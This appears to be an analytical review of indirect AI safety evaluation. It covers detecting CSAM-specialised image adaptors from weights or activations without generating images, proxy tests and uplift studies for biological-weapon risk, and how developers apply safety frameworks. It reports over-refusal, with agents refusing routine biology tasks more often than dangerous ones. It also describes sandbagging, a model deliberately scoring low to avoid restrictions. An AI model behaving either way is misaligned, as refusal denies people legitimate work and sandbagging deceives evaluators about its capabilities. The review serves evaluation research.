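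In April 2026 a team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn named this problem *evaluation without generation*, meaning judging what a model can do, or what somebody has specialised it for, without producing any output. The team examined the model's internal state, which can mean its weights (the stored numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the temporary numbers it computes while running).

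### Why platforms can't rely on descriptions

A platform could read uploaders' descriptions of their files, but these often lack detail, and uploaders can falsify them. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on public information about 63,288 adaptors from one large platform. Only 21% came with a detailed training record. Another 45% listed little more than the underlying image model, the length of training and a single word for triggering the new content.

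Researchers had already found ways to identify an adaptor's content by examining its internals, but these don't suit CSAM. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) describes a method that generates no images and tests it on 690 models that users had shared on Civitai, a large platform for image models. The models depicted celebrities, cartoon characters, video games and films. According to the MIT team, the method needs a few sample pictures of whatever the auditor is looking for, and most auditors cannot lawfully hold samples of CSAM.

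*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system for auditors who don't know what to look for. The system searches for the input that most clearly brings out what the adaptor has learned. It uses the adaptor's weights to narrow the search, then generates images to check the best candidates. That last step makes it unusable on a suspected CSAM adaptor.

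### How Gaussian probing works

Most image generators are *diffusion models*, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture is left. An adaptor changes the calculations in these steps, and therefore the activations, even without a specific prompt.

The MIT team's method, *Gaussian probing*, relies on this. The researchers attach the adaptor to its image model and feed in random noise drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), with no prompt. They record the activations at a few places inside the model and at several moments, then average each measurement over many noise samples. Averaging removes most of the chance variation between samples. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so an average over 512 samples is about 11 times as precise as an average over four.

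A classifier then compares these averages with those of adaptors whose content the researchers already know. It sorts each new adaptor into one of three classes: ordinary content, adult sexual content or CSAM. No step turns the activations into a picture. In *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Vinith Suriyakumar, the MIT graduate student who led the work, told Zewe that the researchers "never run the model all the way to the end".

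How far the noise-removal process runs could matter legally, given the official guidance on data that can be converted into an image. Africa and colleagues ran the whole process when they reproduced Gaussian probing on harmless adaptors. A platform that wanted to do the same with suspected CSAM adaptors would need legal advice first. Other researchers adjust the input to make the classes easier to tell apart, but the MIT team avoided this for legal reasons too. An adjusted input might push a model towards an actual abuse image, and looking for such an input might count as intent to generate the image.

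### Tests on lawful adaptors

The MIT team first trained its own adaptors on collections of harmless pictures and of adult sexual pictures, varying the training method so that the classifier couldn't use it to tell them apart. Gaussian probing separated the two kinds of adaptor almost perfectly. But the pictures in a collection tend to share incidental features such as style and image quality, so a classifier might recognise the collection without picking up anything about sexual content.

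To check for this, the researchers tried to tell apart adaptors from two harmless collections, and then adaptors from two adult collections. A classifier that responds only to sexual content should do no better than chance at either task. Gaussian probing was close to chance for two of the three image models, which suggests it was mostly detecting the content. For the third, it seemed to detect both the content and the collection. A classifier that used the raw weights could often tell any two collections apart.

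The researchers then tested about 1,000 adaptors that users had uploaded to Civitai. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen explicit adaptor higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Gaussian probing reached 0.92, clearly lower than in the controlled tests. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been errors in the labels, which the team had to infer from uploaders' descriptions, sample pictures and users' reports.

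### The test on real CSAM adaptors

The team then tested adaptors that people had specialised for CSAM. Authorised bodies held these files throughout, and the researchers say they never possessed them or accessed any abuse images. For the other two classes, they used adaptors from Civitai. They always trained the classifier on one part of the collection and scored it on the rest, so for the smallest group it had at most 15 CSAM adaptors to learn from.

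| Image model | CSAM adaptors | Missed | Ordinary adaptors flagged as CSAM | Adult adaptors flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 0 | under 1% | about 2–4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4.2% | 1.9% |

The raw weights gave much worse results on the CSAM adaptors, with AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87. Each adaptor has a very large number of weights, and there were few examples to learn from.

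Computing and security constraints limited the team to four noise samples for FLUX.1-dev, instead of 512. That may be why so many ordinary adaptors set off false alarms, although FLUX.1-dev also has a different internal design from the other two.

The flagged adult adaptors are harder to interpret. Some may have been flagged by mistake, but others may come from people who trained them on abuse images and labelled them as adult content. The researchers couldn't generate images to check, so the false-alarm rate for adult adaptors is unknown.

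#### What no misses in 18 cases can show

A method that misses 15% of CSAM adaptors would still catch all 18 adaptors in the test about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, a perfect score therefore excludes only miss rates above about 15%.

The same calculation gives a limit of about 8% for the 34 adaptors and 4% for the 74. To bring the limit below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 CSAM adaptors and miss none.

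These limits also assume that the 18 CSAM adaptors are a random sample of those in circulation. Nobody outside the project can check this, because the team has withheld where the adaptors came from and how they were verified, to avoid helping people find them. If a few offenders made most of the 18, the classifier may have learned those people's habits, and the test amounts to far fewer than 18 separate cases. If the CSAM adaptors came from somewhere other than Civitai, the classifier may have learned to tell the sources apart. The team's checks on lawful adaptors make this less likely, but it hasn't published a similar check for the CSAM adaptors.

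Zewe wrote that the method identified CSAM adaptors "with 100 percent accuracy". That is true of the adaptors in the test, but it omits the false alarms and the sample size. The researchers were more careful in their paper, presenting the result as evidence that the three classes are separable in these data, not as a forecast of near-perfect detection in practice.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for a platform

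When almost everything on a platform is harmless, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose users upload 100,000 adaptors, of which 10 are for CSAM, and the detector catches all 10. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so only 10 of roughly 1,010 flags are correct, or about one in a hundred.

| False-alarm rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
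|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | about 4,200 | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 50% |

The figure of 10 in 100,000 is an illustration, since nobody knows the real proportion. If CSAM adaptors were ten times as common and the false-alarm rate were 1%, about one flag in eleven would be correct.

The detector would still help a platform decide which files to examine first. In the example, it narrows 100,000 files to about 1,000 without missing any of the harmful ones. But the platform shouldn't treat a flag as proof, because that would wrongly link about a thousand people to a serious crime. The MIT team warns that automated filtering could drift towards censorship without clear policies and human oversight.

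Human reviewers, however, have little evidence to work with. They can read the description, look at any sample pictures and check what else the uploader has shared. They can't load the adaptor to see what it produces, so they have to refer doubtful cases to the police or another authorised body. A thousand referrals for every ten real cases would be a heavy burden on investigators. A better detector would be hard to verify, because researchers would have to test it on about 30,000 harmless adaptors without one false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.01%.

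### Reading the adaptor's weights

Africa and colleagues published a different method in July 2026. They examine only the adaptor file and never run the image model, so there is no risk of producing an image, and an ordinary computer processor is enough.

An adaptor works by adding a grid of numbers, Δ*W*, to the weights in some of the model's layers. In the simplest case, its effect on an input *x* is

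Δ*W* *x* = *γ* (*a* · *x*) *w*

Here *a* is the feature of the input that triggers the change, *w* is what the adaptor then adds to the layer's output, and *γ* is the strength of the change. The closer *x* is to *a*, the more of *w* the adaptor adds. Real adaptors are more complicated, but standard linear algebra can find the strongest direction in each grid, which corresponds to *w*. Africa and colleagues join these directions into one list of numbers and give it to a simple classifier. Because a direction has no size, the list doesn't depend on *γ*, so they can compare strong adaptors with weak ones.

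The researchers trained several thousand harmless adaptors and used the age of the people depicted as a proxy, as earlier studies had used proxy concepts in generated images. They used no CSAM adaptors or sexual content, and all the faces were synthetic. The classifier distinguished adaptors for children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993.

Africa and colleagues then checked for other explanations. The three age groups came from the same collection of faces, so differences between collections can't account for the result. The classifier couldn't recover how they had trained each adaptor, and its performance fell to chance when they shuffled the labels. They also trained 270 adaptors on mixtures of adult and child faces. Although the classifier had never seen a mixture, it gave higher probabilities of "child" to adaptors trained on a larger share of children's faces.

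A useful detector must also avoid flagging unrelated content. When Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 adaptors for subjects such as birds, scenes and textures, it gave nearly equal probabilities to all three ages and never put more than 70% on any one. By the same reasoning as for the 18 CSAM adaptors, this rules out a rate of confident false alarms above about 0.5%, which still allows up to 500 false alarms in 100,000 uploads.

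One of their checks gives some reason for caution. They trained a classifier to recognise bird adaptors from two collections of bird photographs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.957. When they trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, the score fell to 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection they used for training. The classifier had clearly learned something about birds, but it performed considerably worse when the source changed, and going from synthetic faces to real abuse imagery is a much bigger change.

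### How the two methods compare

Africa and colleagues ran both methods on the same harmless adaptors. The scores are AUROC.

| Task | Reading the weights | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the people depicted | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Kind of animal | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven broad categories of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |

The comparison may understate how well Gaussian probing works. Africa and colleagues recorded activations at one place in the middle of the model, while the MIT team found that combining activations from several places gave better results.

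On the seven categories, combining the two methods raised the score to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each seems to catch something the other misses. To reduce false alarms, a platform could act only when both methods flag an adaptor. If each had a false-alarm rate of 1% and their mistakes were independent, both would flag a harmless adaptor only 0.01% of the time, and the 1,000 false flags in the earlier example would fall to about 10. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, so the gain would be smaller. The platform would also miss more CSAM adaptors, since it wouldn't act on any that either method failed to flag.

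The two studies support different conclusions. The MIT team has direct evidence about CSAM, but from only 126 adaptors of undisclosed origin. Africa and colleagues have far more adaptors and much better control over them, but their evidence is about age. A detector that recognises children as a subject would also flag an adaptor for illustrating children's books. To find CSAM, it would also have to recognise sexual content and determine whether the adaptor had learned the two together. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee success on CSAM adaptors.

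Mai and colleagues say a result on proxies might not carry over, because abuse content may leave a different kind of trace in the weights and offenders may train their adaptors differently from researchers. An authorised body could check this by running the weight-reading method on the CSAM adaptors from the MIT study, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Both detectors still worked after the researchers altered the adaptors in some simple ways, but someone determined to avoid detection might succeed.

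### Why specialisation is narrower than capability

Both methods detect *specialisation*, meaning that somebody has trained an adaptor towards a certain kind of content. A specialised adaptor can still work badly and, more importantly, a model can be capable of producing abuse images without one. Suriyakumar's statement to Zewe that platforms and police can now "actually test whether a model is capable of generating CSAM" therefore goes further than the evidence.

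A general image model may be able to produce CSAM by combining concepts, and Africa and colleagues cite research suggesting that unmodified models may do so even when nobody intends it. Neither method has been shown to detect this capability, because both studies looked only at what an adaptor changes. A flag is therefore evidence that somebody specialised an adaptor for CSAM, but the lack of a flag doesn't rule out that a model can produce it.

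The MIT team hopes to extend Gaussian probing to models that nobody has adapted. This will probably be much harder, because a classifier needs many labelled examples, and there are tens of thousands of adaptors but far fewer general image models. Somebody would also have to label those models by whether they can produce CSAM, which researchers can't lawfully test.

Specialisation may matter more than capability for enforcement, because the new English offence of possessing an image generator depends on what it was made for. But Mai and colleagues say it is still an open question how much evidence of specialisation is enough to establish intent. An adaptor might also have been trained only on lawful pictures of adults and children.

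Investigators can try *membership inference* to test whether a particular picture was in an adaptor's training data. Mai and colleagues report that it works better on small adaptors that have learned their few training pictures too closely, as CSAM adaptors often have. The method isn't yet consistently reliable at the very low false-alarm rates that legal cases require. The tester also needs the picture itself, so with CSAM only a body that may lawfully hold it could run the test.

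Finally, the capability may not be in any single file. In an example from Mai and colleagues, someone combines a general image-editing model with an adaptor for one person's likeness. Each has lawful uses, and a detector that examined them separately could correctly report that neither is specialised for abuse. Checking every combination isn't practical. The 63,288 adaptors that Africa and colleagues surveyed would make about two billion pairs, although many pairs wouldn't work with the same image model. Investigators who find several components on one computer have no established way to measure how much each contributes to what the set can do.

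## How far the indirect results can be trusted

A proxy score is evidence about a target capability only if there is good reason to think the two are correlated. Psychologists have worked on this problem for about seventy years, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly. AI researchers have recently begun to borrow their methods.

### Validity in measurement theory

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. A construct is a theoretical quantity, such as intelligence, that nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, traces it to tests of traits such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capabilities as constructs.

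Another psychologist, Samuel Messick, later argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, more than of the test. A low score on a virology test can therefore be good evidence that a model is harmless, even though a high score may be poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the main kinds of evidence:

- *Content validity* is how much of the capability the test covers. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* acknowledges that its biological and chemical tests concentrate on knowledge and experimental design and leave out other abilities that could matter in real use.
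- *Criterion validity* is how well the score correlates with an outcome outside the test, as when an employer checks whether applicants with high scores turn out to be better at the job.
- *Convergent and discriminant evidence* comes from comparing tests with each other. A score should correlate with tests of related abilities and not with tests of unrelated ones.

Discriminant evidence is hard to get for AI because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. If virology scores rise along with law exam scores, the virology test may be measuring little more than general ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant checks to 56 benchmarks and reports that these checks can expose substantial problems in individual benchmarks. For later work, it suggests removing what all the benchmarks have in common and then examining the correlations that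 remain.

A model may also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that some benchmarks on DNA and protein sequences can be solved with simple statistics, such as the length of a sequence. A model that understands biology could therefore get the same score as one that has only spotted a trivial pattern.

Few developers of AI tests have done this kind of checking. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes the evidence for most benchmarks as underdeveloped, partly because their designers often don't define the ability they mean to measure.

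### The outcome that nobody may observe

The most persuasive evidence for a proxy is usually criterion validity, which means that its results predict the real outcome. That evidence is missing for these capabilities. Unlike personality, they have a real outcome to compare the test against, but nobody is allowed to produce it.

A simple model from measurement theory shows what this costs. Suppose a score *x* depends partly on a capability *c* and partly on everything else, *e*, such as the format of the questions:

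*x* = *λc* + *e*

If *x* and *c* are on a standard scale, *λ* is the correlation between the score and the capability. Nobody can observe *c*, but three tests of the same capability are enough to estimate each test's *λ*, provided their errors are unrelated. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.64, for example, each test has a *λ* of 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Three written biology tests could easily correlate this strongly. But success at the real task also has a *λ*, which can't be estimated from correlations between proxies alone, so the three tests might all be excellent measures of something that has little to do with making a weapon.

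Vaccaro and colleagues have proposed describing each task by 18 numbers, such as how much biology it requires and how long it takes, and using these to calculate how similar two tasks are. By comparing many pairs of tasks, researchers would learn how similar a proxy has to be to the target before uplift on the proxy predicts uplift on the target.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example, a laboratory design task and a planning task have a similarity of 0.78, which gives an 88% probability that the first is a valid proxy for the second. They chose the formula's numbers only as an illustration, and the same numbers would give two tasks with a similarity of zero a 68% probability of being a valid pair. The example also sets a low standard for "valid", a correlation of 0.25, which means that the proxy accounts for about 6% of the variation in the target.

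Real data could fix both problems, but fitting the formula requires uplift scores on the target tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues would therefore begin with safe tasks, check that results on each one predict results on similar tasks, and only then extend them to less similar tasks. This sensible plan would expose bad proxies, but the last step, from the most realistic safe task to the dangerous one, would still be an extrapolation.

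### From failure to absence

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often assume a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it didn't show in testing. This assumption is reasonable if the proxy task is no harder than the target task and the evaluators got the model's best performance.

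How far a test result can be trusted depends heavily on elicitation, as an invented example shows. Suppose that before a test there is a 50% chance that a model has the target capability.

| Test | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance the model is capable after a fail | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out test, good elicitation | 95% | 60% | 11% | 61% |
| Same test, poor elicitation | 70% | 45% | 35% | 61% |
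| Rule-in test | 40% | 2% | 38% | 95% |

If a model fails the rule-out test with good elicitation, the chance that it has the dangerous capability falls from 50% to 11%, which is fairly reassuring. With poor elicitation, a fail lowers the chance only to 35%. A pass means nearly the same thing in both cases, because poor elicitation only makes models look less capable.

A proxy can also be harder than the target for reasons unrelated to danger. The Virology Capabilities Test gives no credit for an answer that is mostly right, and ABC-Bench requires a Python program, though a biologist might use ordinary design software and an attacker could use any method that worked. For image models, nobody knows whether a child wearing glasses is harder or easier to draw than the illegal combination it replaces, so even if a model failed that proxy completely, the result would be weak evidence of safety.

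Refusals cause a similar problem. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents 107 biology tasks, some adapted from routine published research and others written to be dangerous. Nearly every agent setup refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones, with refusal rates ranging from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on dangerous ones. This is probably because the routine tasks were full of alarming words such as "pathogen", while an agent sometimes had to open an attached file to discover the risk in a dangerous task. A harmless proxy on a sensitive subject may therefore set off more refusals than the dangerous task it stands in for. An evaluator who counts refusals as wrong answers could conclude that a model lacks knowledge it would readily use to help an attacker.

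Helpful-only models largely remove this problem, but testing them may still understate what somebody could get a model to do. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that developers should also train versions to be as good as possible at a dangerous task and test those. When the article appeared, OpenAI was the only leading company that had committed to doing so, and there was little evidence of how far it had followed through. Righetti notes in his article for METR that even a thorough test before release can miss later improvements, because outsiders may spend months building tools that make the model more useful.

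*Sandbagging*, where a model scores badly on purpose, is harder to deal with. A model might do this if, for instance, it has inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions, and its answers could look just like those of a model that doesn't know the subject. Proxy tests may be especially vulnerable, since a long series of multiple-choice questions about viruses is easy to recognise as a test. One advantage of uplift studies, which test people, is that their conversations with the model look more like ordinary use.

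Evaluators can check for deliberate underperformance by looking for suspicious patterns, such as a model that does well on every neighbouring subject and badly on the sensitive one. But developers sometimes remove sensitive material from the training data, which would produce the same pattern. If a model can and would underperform deliberately, a low score means very little without other evidence.

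### From success to danger

Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, describes a "weird one-directionality" in tests for biological risk. A model that fails is probably safe, but people can still reasonably doubt that a model that passes is dangerous. He imagines an AI company whose model passes a difficult knowledge test, only for sceptics to reply that knowing facts is different from solving practical problems. The next model passes a troubleshooting test, and the sceptics reply that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask. When a later model helps beginners in a laboratory, the sceptics point out that the virus was harmless and perhaps easier to make, that the beginners had a proper laboratory, and that an attacker would also have to obtain materials and plan the attack.

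Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make the fullest sceptical case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argue that getting information is only an early step towards causing harm, because somebody must still make a dangerous agent and release it, which takes specialist training, materials and a well-equipped laboratory. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They also adapt a US National Academies table that rates the barriers to making five broad types of pathogen, and every rating is "medium" or higher. They think specialised AI tools for biology don't remove these barriers, because using the tools well also takes expertise and a design still has to work outside the computer.

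Peppin and colleagues also found the evidence of uplift to be weak. An early study had students plan an attack with chatbots and concluded that AI would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but it had no control group. Three later studies compared AI with the internet. RAND's and OpenAI's found no statistically significant uplift, and Anthropic's reported "minor uplift" without saying whether it was significant. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, took part in all three, so the studies may share its assumptions about what an attack involves.

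They concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk, not an immediate threat, and warned against reading this as a dismissal. They were right that nobody had measured how better information changes the chance of a completed attack. Their stronger claim, that publicly available models did not meaningfully increase the risk, is harder to defend because it relies on studies that used models from 2023 and early 2024 and were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

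Later evidence has weakened the part of their case about information. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on written and computer tasks. They argue that AI may be lowering one of the most important barriers to biological weapons, the need for expertise and tacit knowledge. The gains in expertise are well supported, but the claim about tacit knowledge goes beyond their data because nobody in the study handled any materials. Zhang and colleagues call the effect in a physical laboratory an urgent open question.

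Others doubt that laboratory skill is much of a barrier. One reader, who had learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern, called it a "very thin line of defense" in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*. The reader argued that many people have worked in a laboratory and that one of them could teach an attacker the basics. The reader also pointed out that a low success rate isn't reassuring if many people try. For example, if 20 attackers each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18%.

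Whatever keeps novices out doesn't stop the 30,000 people who already have the skills and the laboratory, and AI might help them do something more ambitious. The RAND and OpenAI studies included people with experience in biology, but the models they used are now long out of date. The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Active Site tested only novices, so there is little evidence on how much current models help experts.

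Part of the disagreement is about which mistake would be worse, so two people could agree about every study and still disagree about what to do with a model that has passed a proxy test. Peppin and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and worry that money and political attention will go to a speculative danger. Vaccaro and colleagues think that overlooking a real danger would be worse than a false alarm, so they would act on weaker evidence.

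### Written results against laboratory results

Comparing written proxies with laboratory trials is the closest thing to a check on them. A trial with a harmless virus is also a proxy, but a more realistic one. If success on written tests doesn't carry over even to these trials, it is poor evidence of success at something harder.

The study by Zhang and colleagues and the Active Site trial both tested models from 2025, but their results look very different. In the Zhang study, accuracy on written and computer tasks was about three and a half times as high with AI. If novices without AI get 5% right, the paper's confidence interval corresponds to a ratio between about 2.4 and 5.3. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical laboratory task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which barely overlaps with the range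 from the Zhang study.

Part of this gap arises because the ratio can't rise much when most people already succeed without AI. In the laboratory study, 78% of people without AI succeeded at handling small volumes of liquid, so the ratio for that task couldn't have exceeded 1.28 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. Tasks with low success rates allow a fairer comparison, and both studies had one on assembling DNA. In the computer study, 17% of novices' work was correct without AI and 78% with it. In the laboratory study, 18% of people succeeded without AI and 16% with it. The computer task covered only the design, while people in the laboratory also had to choose materials and do the work by hand.

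The setting isn't the only difference between the studies, so it may not explain the whole gap.

| | Written and computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 people from non-science subjects for the written questions, 47 with science backgrounds and programming skills for the coding | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, half from biological subjects |
| Assignment | Alternating for the written questions, random for the coding | Random |
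| Models | Several from 2025, with their usual safeguards | Several from 2025, without safety classifiers |
| Time | Mostly 90 minutes a question, up to 13 hours for the longest task | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Who worded the problem | An expert | The participant |
| Measure of success | Agreement with a marking key | A physical sample that passed a test |

The choice of models probably doesn't explain the weaker laboratory result. Participants in both studies could use o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those in the laboratory had Claude Opus 4 from the start and faced fewer safeguards.

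The wording of benchmark questions could affect the results a great deal. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, so a novice can copy a question into a chatbot. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice a problem and describe it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also fail to recognise a bad answer or think of the right follow-up question. If they are right, written tests overestimate how much AI helps beginners, but may be more accurate for people with some training.

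Hong and colleagues also think their trial may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve. The written study had the same weakness, since the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same people both kinds of task with the same models, and having experts word the problems for half of the participants. Until someone does, the comparison shows only that high written scores in 2025 did not translate into a large gain for novices in the laboratory, so they were poor rule-in evidence for that group. The models in the trial had already done well on written tests, so the comparison provides less evidence about how much a low-scoring model would help.

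### Forecasts that link a score to a risk

When researchers can't observe an outcome, they sometimes ask experts to estimate how a test result would change its likelihood. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts didn't expect a model to do this before 2030, but o3 appeared to have done so by the time the survey was published.

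These figures translate a test score into a fivefold increase in risk, as a policymaker would want, but they measure expert opinion about the link between the proxy and the target. Checking them would also take a very long time. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at a risk of 0.3% a year and 86% at 1.5%, so a decade without one would be almost as likely at the higher rate as at the lower.

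Forecasts about the laboratory trial were easier to check. The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but it made no clear difference. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science too. According to Righetti's article for METR, the trial led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Lowering them seems right, although a trial with nine successes in total is a weak reason for a large change.

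### Ways to check a proxy

#### A large, realistic trial

Righetti proposed a "gold standard" test in 2024 on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, about three months and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage. They would have to find instructions, buy equipment and learn the practical skills on their own, and anyone who succeeded would win a large prize. Righetti expects that experts who dispute every easier test might accept success in this one as proof of serious danger.

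The Active Site trial, which he later helped to run, was a partial version of this. Participants received a laboratory and materials and were never asked to combine the tasks. In a full version with 153 participants, the individual budgets alone would come to $7.7 million, about four times the total cost of the Active Site trial. If success were as rare as in that trial, detecting a doubling of the success rate would take about 700 people and $35 million.

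Such a trial would also teach hundreds of people how to make a virus. Righetti suggests using a virus known to be defective, having an expert ready to step in, and leaving the most dangerous steps to a trusted team that works with law enforcement. Each precaution makes the trial safer but a little less realistic. For example, participants would no longer have to complete the most dangerous steps themselves.

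People would also have to agree beforehand on what the result would mean. Righetti asks whether a 5% or a 50% success rate would justify drastic action. A commenter on LessWrong asked what would follow if both groups did well. The reply was that this would be bad news about biology but would not show that AI was responsible, so stronger safeguards on models would probably do little to reduce the danger.

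The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, describes a similar idea called a *limit eval*, the hardest test of a dangerous capability that anyone could feasibly run. An example is having a model guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon. Evaluators could then design tests that are easier to run, so that a model that failed them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. Researchers can check this link by running both tests on the same models. They would still have to judge whether the safe task was as difficult as the real one.

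Money may not be the main obstacle to running such trials regularly. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million, much less than a trial, but most benchmarks become too easy for models within months, so the gap in yearly costs is smaller than the gap for a single test. He thinks people who can organise a trial are scarcer than the money to fund one.

#### Several proxies with different weaknesses

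Liu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks together cover a wide range of relevant abilities. This helps most when the tests have different weaknesses. Suppose each of two tests wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both clear it only 1% of the time. If both fail for the same reason, such as poor elicitation, the figure stays at 10%, and the second test increases confidence in the result without making it more reliable. Two written tests will probably share more weaknesses than a written test and a laboratory trial.

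Checking for shared weaknesses takes detailed data. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* describes a method that needs relatively little new testing, in which the designer of a new test runs it on models whose scores on many other tests are already public. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for developers to publish results for every question, not only totals. For weapons tests, this partly conflicts with secrecy, but a developer could publish which numbered questions each model got right and withhold the wording. Outsiders could then look for odd patterns, although they couldn't judge whether the questions were good.

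#### Authorised tests on real material

For CSAM, the missing comparison is possible in principle. Mai and colleagues propose that authorised organisations repeat proxy studies on real data under the new British testing defence. They want researchers to find out when a proxy's results carry over to real abuse material.

The MIT team's work on Gaussian probing shows that such a comparison can be useful. The team developed the method on lawful adaptors, and the method then worked on all 126 CSAM adaptors that authorised bodies held. That test covered only detection and required no new images. Nobody has published a similar check of whether a model's success with a harmless combination, such as a child wearing glasses, predicts its ability to produce CSAM.

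An authorised tester would only need to show that the lawful proxy ranks models, or safeguards, in the same order as the direct test, even if the two success rates differ. Developers could then use the proxy with more confidence, and a few direct tests might make many later ones unnecessary.

No comparable solution exists for biological or chemical weapons, because nobody can authorise an evaluator to build such a weapon. Government specialists could compare public tests with classified questions, but both are written tests, so the practical work would remain untested.

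Validating a CSAM proxy requires somebody to create actual CSAM, which would harm victims and could traumatise the staff who judged it. The validation might also go out of date, because a new type of image model could combine concepts differently. Testers would then have to generate more abuse images to find out whether the proxy still worked.

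## How developers decide on indirect evidence

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how dangerous a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework. Each contains thresholds that describe a target capability, proxy tests for judging whether a model has reached them, and some rule for doubtful cases.

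The thresholds describe what people could do with a model, so they contain no test scores. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two for chemical and biological weapons. The table takes Anthropic's from MCNAIR's summary and OpenAI's from its 2025 framework.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to create, obtain and deploy known weapons | CB-2: the model lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon would require |
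| OpenAI | High: the model meaningfully helps a novice to create a known threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |

OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the measurement includes small gains that accumulate from one model to the next.

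A developer still has to decide what score on each proxy would be worrying, and what to do when the scores disagree. It could keep its ordinary safeguards until the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold, or apply stronger ones until the evidence shows that it hasn't. If the tests can show neither, as happened twice in 2025, the choice between these rules determines which safeguards apply.

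### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports ten sets of results on biological weapons. (A system card is a long model card.) The results include those from the plan-writing trials, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, virology questions with images, LAB-Bench and short computational tasks.

Opus 4 had outscored virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it fell well short of Anthropic's mark for significant additional risk in the plan-writing trial, which came closest to the wording of the threshold. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule the danger out, so it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections, including filters that block a narrow range of weapons content in real time and tighter security against theft of the model. The company said openly that it hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.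 If Anthropic had required proof of that before acting, Opus 4 would have kept its ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic did rule out the danger for Claude Sonnet 4, which it released with ordinary safeguards. The plan-writing trial was too small to tell the two models apart, so Anthropic must have based its decision to treat them differently mostly on the other tests and on judgement.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

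ChatGPT agent could operate a web browser, run code and connect to a user's other data. OpenAI treated it as High for biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards that go with that rating. It acknowledged that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in the way the High threshold describes.

OpenAI's evidence came mainly from tests of the model alone, such as questions about the stages of making a biological threat and troubleshooting problems in virology. It included no new trial with human participants. OpenAI had already written in February 2025 that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known threats, so the new rating followed a trend in scores more than any single result.

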